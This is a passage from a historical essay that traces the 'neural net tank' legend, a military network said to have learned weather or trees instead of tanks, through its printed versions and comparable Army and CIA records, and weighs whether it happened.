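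The same reader remembered reading about a DARPA project to distinguish American, European and Russian tanks. As the reader recalled it, the system had learned to find trees, because the American tanks stood in the open and the Russian ones in forests. A published report would be far better evidence than any of the recollections, but the reader could not remember whether the account was in a journal or a textbook.

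A Reddit user, mantrap2, wrote in 2015 about Army tests of missile seekers in the 1980s. A seeker is the part of a missile that finds the target, and these used image recognition. According to the post, they did very well against NATO tanks in northern Germany and very badly elsewhere, because they were responding mainly to the trees. They also responded strongly to other vehicles in the same forests, but not at all to tanks on desert ranges.

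These tests are the right way to detect a confound because each changes either the target or the background but not both. Fredkin and Minsky described nothing comparable. The account is plausible, since Ratches and colleagues reported that the Army's early recognition systems did much worse in conditions outside their training data. But it involves trees rather than weather, and mantrap2 did not name the missile or claim to have been at the tests, so very little of the account can be checked.

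## The tank story in print, compared with the records

Fredkin, Minsky and the Reddit user all gave their accounts after 2010, but the oldest versions of the tank story that anyone can still check date from 1991 and 1992. In late 1991 the BBC broadcast a series on the history of computers, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* places a version of the story about 34 minutes into the fourth episode. *The Thinking machine*, the catalog entry for the episode at the Australian museum ACMI, credits it to the BBC and the Boston station WGBH. According to COIT's *The Machine That Changed the World*, both Minsky and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took part, and Branwen infers that Dreyfus was telling the story by then.

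### From "legend" to fact

Dreyfus, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued since the 1960s that computers could not acquire common sense from rules and facts. By 1992 neural networks were displacing that kind of artificial intelligence, and he and his brother Stuart turned to the networks' limits. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications." (Connectionism is another name for research on neural networks.)

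In their version, the Army trains a network in the early days of the perceptron, using pictures of woods without tanks and pictures of the same woods with tanks "clearly sticking out from behind trees." The network also correctly sorts pictures it was not trained on. To make sure, the researchers take more pictures in the same woods, and the network fails completely on them. Finally someone notices that the tanks were photographed on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows.

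The brothers wanted an example for a philosophical argument. A designer expects a network to group things of the same type, but the training examples never fully settle what counts as the same type. When the network gives a strange answer, one can equally well say that it failed to generalize or that it was using a different definition all along. The argument doesn't depend on whether the Army ever did the experiment, and the brothers cited no source for the story. Elsewhere in the article, they complained that the few success stories about networks came from publicizing the best of many trials. They scrutinized this story of failure less, although they did call it a legend.

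Hubert Dreyfus reused the passage without that word the same year in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), where he asked readers to consider "one of connectionism's first applications." He gave no note for the Army's experiment, though a quotation from Borges on the next page has one. He also changed the woods to a forest and said the pictures with tanks came from "a later day," which prepares the reader for the change in the weather.

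The book revises *What Computers Can't Do*, from 1972. Branwen reports that the tank story is not in the original, even though Dreyfus discussed early pattern recognition there and emphasized the field's failures. Dreyfus probably had not heard the story by 1972. If it began with a talk in 1964, it either spread slowly or did not reach one of the people most likely to repeat it.

### A query, 200 photographs and a change in the weather

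In September 1994, Fernando Pereira of AT&T Bell Laboratories asked in the RISKS Digest (1994), an online forum on the dangers of computers, whether the tank story had really happened or was only "urban folklore." He included the story in parentheses in his reply to a discussion of whether a bank could use a neural network to hide discrimination in its lending. He argued that developers should document how a model performs on test data and take responsibility for its biases.

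In Pereira's version, a defense contractor builds the network, and it fails on new pictures from the client. The network had done very well on the contractor's test data, which shows a limit to Pereira's own recommendation. He also mentioned new test sets, though, and in the story the mistake shows up only on a new set.

Fraser (1998), a short web page, moved the story to the 1980s and added specific numbers. In its version, the Pentagon wants every tank to carry a camera that will warn the crew of threats. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone, and lock half of each group in a vault. After training, the network correctly classifies every photograph from the vault, but its answers on a new set from the Pentagon are random. This time the tanks were photographed on the cloudy day, and the network had learned the color of the sky.

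Fraser thought the story might be apocryphal but said this "doesn't really matter," because the story shows how hard it is to understand a network with more than a few dozen units. Fraser's page also describes training as randomly changing the weights until the network gives the right answer. Neither Rosenblatt's rule nor backpropagation works that way, so Fraser was probably not relying on a technical report.

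*The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture*, a 2003 textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur, has the same 200 photographs, the same detail about the sky, and the same joke about the proud owner of an expensive machine for telling whether the sun is out. The textbook version must come from Fraser or from a source both used. But Null and Lobur left out the doubt, as Dreyfus's book had, and told students that the US military had conducted "a research project exactly like the one we just described."

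Eliezer Yudkowsky retold the tank story in 2008, writing that he had seen several versions and had never tracked down an original source. His version has 200 photographs, half of them used for testing, with the tanks photographed under cloudy skies. The researchers deliver the network to the Pentagon, which returns it because it does no better than chance.

Other writers changed more of the story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many of their versions, including a 2002 computer science lecture at Rice University, a 2007 statistics guide by Gordon Rugg and a 2012 introduction to artificial intelligence by Blay Whitby. An undated software tutorial, SANN's *Tanks A Lot!*, tells the story as an "urban myth" about research in the Reagan years on distinguishing Soviet tanks from American ones.

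| Version | Date and sponsor in the story | Scene | Photographs | Misleading cue | How the mistake came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early perceptron days, US Army | Woods with and without tanks | No number | Shadows; tanks in sun | Researchers photographed the same woods again |
| Pereira, 1994 | No date, US defense contractor | Tanks in vegetation | No number | Average brightness | The client supplied new pictures |
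| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s, Pentagon | Trees with and without tanks | 200 | Color of the sky; tanks under cloud | The Pentagon commissioned new pictures |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Gulf War of 1991, US military | Friendly and enemy tanks | No number | Blue sky and sharp pictures, or fuzzy ones | Robot tanks shot at everything or nothing |
| Rugg, 2007 | No date, NATO | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | No number | Arizona sun or gray winter steppe | A demonstration for the military failed |
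| Yudkowsky, 2008 | No date, US Army | Trees with and without camouflaged tanks | 200 | Tanks under cloud | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
| Minsky, 2011 | No date, military purpose | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | No number | Film development | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | No date or sponsor | Army range with sand dunes | No number | Angle of shadows, morning or afternoon | The network reported a tank that was completely hidden |

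These contradictions don't prove that the story is false, because retellings of real events also pick up errors. When two versions disagree about the weather, at least one is wrong, but the other may be right.

In Branwen's collection, the four versions from before 1998 that give the weather for both the tanks and the empty scenes all put the tanks in the sun. Six later ones, beginning with Fraser's, put them under clouds. The figure of 200 photographs appears only among those six. It looks as if Fraser, or someone Fraser had heard or read, reversed the weather and added the number, and other writers then copied both.

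In Fredkin's 2013 email, the tanks are in the sun. He was writing to Yudkowsky, whose published version had them under clouds, so he did not take that detail from there. He could have taken it from Dreyfus, however, and a guess between sun and clouds would match Dreyfus half the time.

### Details that do not fit the explanation

In the versions by Fraser, Null and Lobur, and Rugg, the network gives random answers on the new photographs. A network that had learned "cloudy means tank" would do that only if the weather varied across the new photographs and was unrelated to the tanks. If the new photographs all came from a single day, it would give the same answer every time, and anyone who read the list of answers would notice. In Fraser's version, the cause stays a mystery "for a long time," which would be unlikely if every answer were the same.

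Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote only that the network could not distinguish the new pictures with tanks from those without. That result is consistent with photographs taken on a single day, so the earliest printed version makes better sense than the more detailed 1998 version.

Some writers described a different mistake. In Andrew Ilachinski's 2001 book on cellular automata, the network fails on the first pictures from outside its training set, as it would if it had memorized the training pictures. A network that had learned the weather would have passed a test on held-back pictures from the same days, so the story has to include both a successful test and a later failure. Branwen notes that tellers often confuse the two errors.

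The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of real failures involving artificial intelligence, includes the story under the title *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. The entry lists Branwen's essay as a supporting report, but Branwen states in the essay's subtitle that the incident "probably never happened," so the entry adds no evidence that it did.

### The story's elements in the records

The printed versions share a core of six elements, and the military programs left records of most of them.

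| Element of the story | Closest record | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Army pays for the work | Philco's tank detector, 1962 to 1964 | Nothing |
| The photographs show tanks | Philco's aerial photographs; the CIA scanner's test images, 1966 | Tanks hidden among trees |
| The machine is an early neural network | Philco's layers of threshold units | Training, since Philco calculated the weights |
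| It succeeds on held-out images | Philco's 100 correct answers out of 100 | Nothing |
| It fails on new images | The Army's tests of early recognition systems in the 1980s | An early network, and a fall from perfect to chance |
| The cause is the weather | Fredkin's remark after a talk | Any test or measurement |

Philco's project alone has most of the first four elements. An Army-funded study of tank recognition in 1964 would naturally use photographs of tanks, and threshold units were a common choice for such machines, so the match is less remarkable than it looks. The perfect score on held-out images is more distinctive. By comparison, the CIA's scanner averaged about 75 percent when tanks and backgrounds were weighted equally.

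The story's tanks behind trees are harder to find in the records. Philco's researchers wrote their specification for targets in plain view, and the CIA's contractor chose tanks with clear outlines for its final experiments. Rapp's tank stood in front of a grove in 1970. The DARPA study included a laser radar image of a tank behind two trees, but the network only filled in the outline.

The records contain weaker versions of the story's failure on new images. The CIA's machine made no errors on its training set but many on its first test, and its engineers suspected over-training. The Army's early recognition systems, which were statistical classifiers, did significantly worse on targets and conditions outside their training data, but nobody traced their failures to the weather. No known report describes a tank detector that passed one test perfectly and then performed at chance on the next.

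No known report describes a detector that recognized the weather. Researchers did find other confounds in military images, including the size and viewing angle of vehicles in Maryland's infrared collection and the ground around the vehicles in the MSTAR radar images. Neither case is the source of the story, because the Maryland researchers caught the problem before their system was deployed, and MSTAR came after the story was in print.

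In several versions of the story, the Pentagon discovers the failure and rejects the machine. The Army did end its support for Philco's design, but according to Kanal it did so because it had come to prefer optical filtering. Outsiders would have seen a perfect result in 1964, then secrecy, then nothing further, and could easily have assumed that the machine had failed and the Army was hiding it.

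### Branwen's theory of the origin

Branwen proposes that the story grew from Philco's real experiment and Fredkin's question. The theory has seven steps, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

1. Kanal and Randall describe their tank detector at a conference, with Fredkin in the audience. Nilsson documents their talk at the WESCON convention in Los Angeles in August 1964, somewhat later than Branwen's estimate of 1960 to 1963. Fredkin's presence is an inference.
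2. Fredkin asks whether the machine has learned only to measure brightness. The sole evidence is his own email, half a century later.
3. The speakers can't settle the question on the spot, so it remains open. This is an inference, and a doubtful one if the speakers came from Philco. Their group had known since 1962 that the Laplacian removes absolute brightness, so they should have had an answer ready.
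4. Fredkin or another listener repeats the objection, and as it passes from person to person, a possible flaw becomes an actual one. This is an inference. The earliest trace of anyone telling the story is Brew's memory of hearing it in 1984, and that version had pigeons.
5. The story spreads because nobody contradicts it. Kanal documented the Army's secrecy, and Harley told Nilsson how the group broke up. That the secrecy allowed the rumor to spread is an inference. The designers were not completely silent, either, since they published a defense of their approach in 1968.
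6. People fill the gaps in the anecdote by inventing how the researchers discovered their mistake and why the pictures differed. The printed versions document changes of this kind after 1992, but for the earlier decades it is an inference.
7. Dreyfus hears a version and publishes it, and it becomes the standard one. His article and book are documented. Nobody knows where he heard the story.

The theory depends most on Fredkin's question having been retold as a finding, for which there is no direct evidence. But published accounts of another experiment changed in a similar way within about a year. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the pictures, to test whether people would notice the flaw when a program explained the classifier's answers. In June 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk cited their work as a case of a network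 that had learned the wrong thing by accident. Branwen quotes both texts. The example shows only that Fredkin's question could have changed in a similar way over decades of retelling.

The most detailed versions of the story, with 200 photographs and tanks under clouds, differ from Dreyfus's on both points. Branwen thinks that careful writers keep the story stable by returning to Dreyfus's version, and this also needs correcting. Philco's experiment did use 200 photographs, half of them for testing. Fraser may just have picked round numbers. If he didn't, a version with Philco's numbers was circulating separately from Dreyfus's, which would strengthen the connection to Philco but weaken the idea that later versions all go back to one book.

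Branwen also considered whether the story could have come from some other Army program, and argued that such a program should have left spinoffs and reports. Branwen's searches for early work on neural networks and tanks mostly found papers about chemical mixing tanks. There was more military work on recognizing tanks than those searches suggested, including the CIA's slit scanner. The surviving reports describe no failure like the one in the story, which gives Branwen's conclusion some support, but there were also more projects in which such a failure could have occurred.

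### Reasons for doubt

Kaufman, who investigated the story in 2015, thought someone had probably made it up. A commenter on the website LessWrong had suggested that it came from military sensor data collected at Fort Carson in November 1993, but Kaufman dismissed this because the Dreyfus brothers' article was already in print by then.

His first reason was that even the earliest sources called the story a legend or possibly apocryphal. He assumed that the events could have happened only five to ten years before 1992, and it would be strange for the details of a real project to be lost so quickly. In 2017, after a commenter pointed him to Kanal and Randall's paper, he acknowledged that he had assumed too recent a date. The Dreyfus brothers had put the story in the early days of the perceptron. A true story can easily lose its names and dates in thirty years, so the word "legend" is much weaker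 evidence than he first thought.

Kaufman also noted that the story lets people feel superior to the experts of the day, and that experts might be expected to know better. This helps explain why people enjoy repeating the story, but it is a poor reason to think the mistake never happened. Thomas Dietterich was an experienced machine learning researcher when his team's classifier learned to recognize bubbles instead of insects, which he called "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)."

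Kaufman's other reason was that people who had worked on such projects had stayed silent. Their silence counts less against Philco, because of the secrecy Harley described, than against projects whose members were free to talk.

Branwen has a better argument, based on the missing citations. Popular stories about real events can usually be traced, through one or two intermediate sources, to a recognizable original, even if the story has distorted it. For example, people often repeat that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That story is wrong, but it can be traced to the 1955 proposal, which was for ten people to work for two months and make a significant advance. Writers who cite a source for the tank story generally cite Dreyfus or someone equally recent, and the story can't be traced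 further back from there.

The citations could also be missing because the original report was secret or the story began with a conversation. Their absence is therefore strong evidence against a published experiment but weaker evidence against a classified one.

### Why the question remains open

Dietterich's account is an example of a well-documented case. It comes from the person responsible, who explains how the bubbles came to differ and gives evidence that the classifier used them.

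Even if taken as true, the tank story contains no evidence that the network relied on the weather. In most versions, someone looks at the old photographs and notices the difference in weather, which shows only that the network could have used it. The researchers could have darkened the sunny pictures and brightened the cloudy ones to see whether the network changed its answers, but nobody in the printed versions does this. Even if a real detector failed on new pictures and its builders blamed the weather, they might have been wrong about the cause.

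Cases like Dietterich's make it more plausible that some tank project had a similar problem, because the mistake is easy to make when people collect each class of pictures separately. They are not evidence about Philco or any other particular project. Branwen would rather people used real cases and stopped telling the tank story, since treating the problem as a myth doesn't show how common or serious it is. Fraser thought it didn't matter whether the story was true. That may be so for someone who only wants to explain what a confound is, but Null and Lobur presented the same story to students as the history of an actual military project.

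Branwen writes in the essay's subtitle that the story "probably" did not happen, but in the introduction calls it "definitely not real as usually told." The second claim is easy to defend because the usual versions include details that people evidently added, such as the vault and the robot tanks. That claim leaves open whether some detector once failed because of lighting.

Philco's classified final reports might record whether the engineers tested the machine on photographs taken on other days, and whether the pictures with and without tanks came from the same rolls of film. A good result on new film would be strong evidence against a failure at Philco, though Fredkin's question could still have started the rumor. Such a result would not rule out a failure at Douglas, Lockheed or another of the companies that Nilsson lists as working on the same problem.
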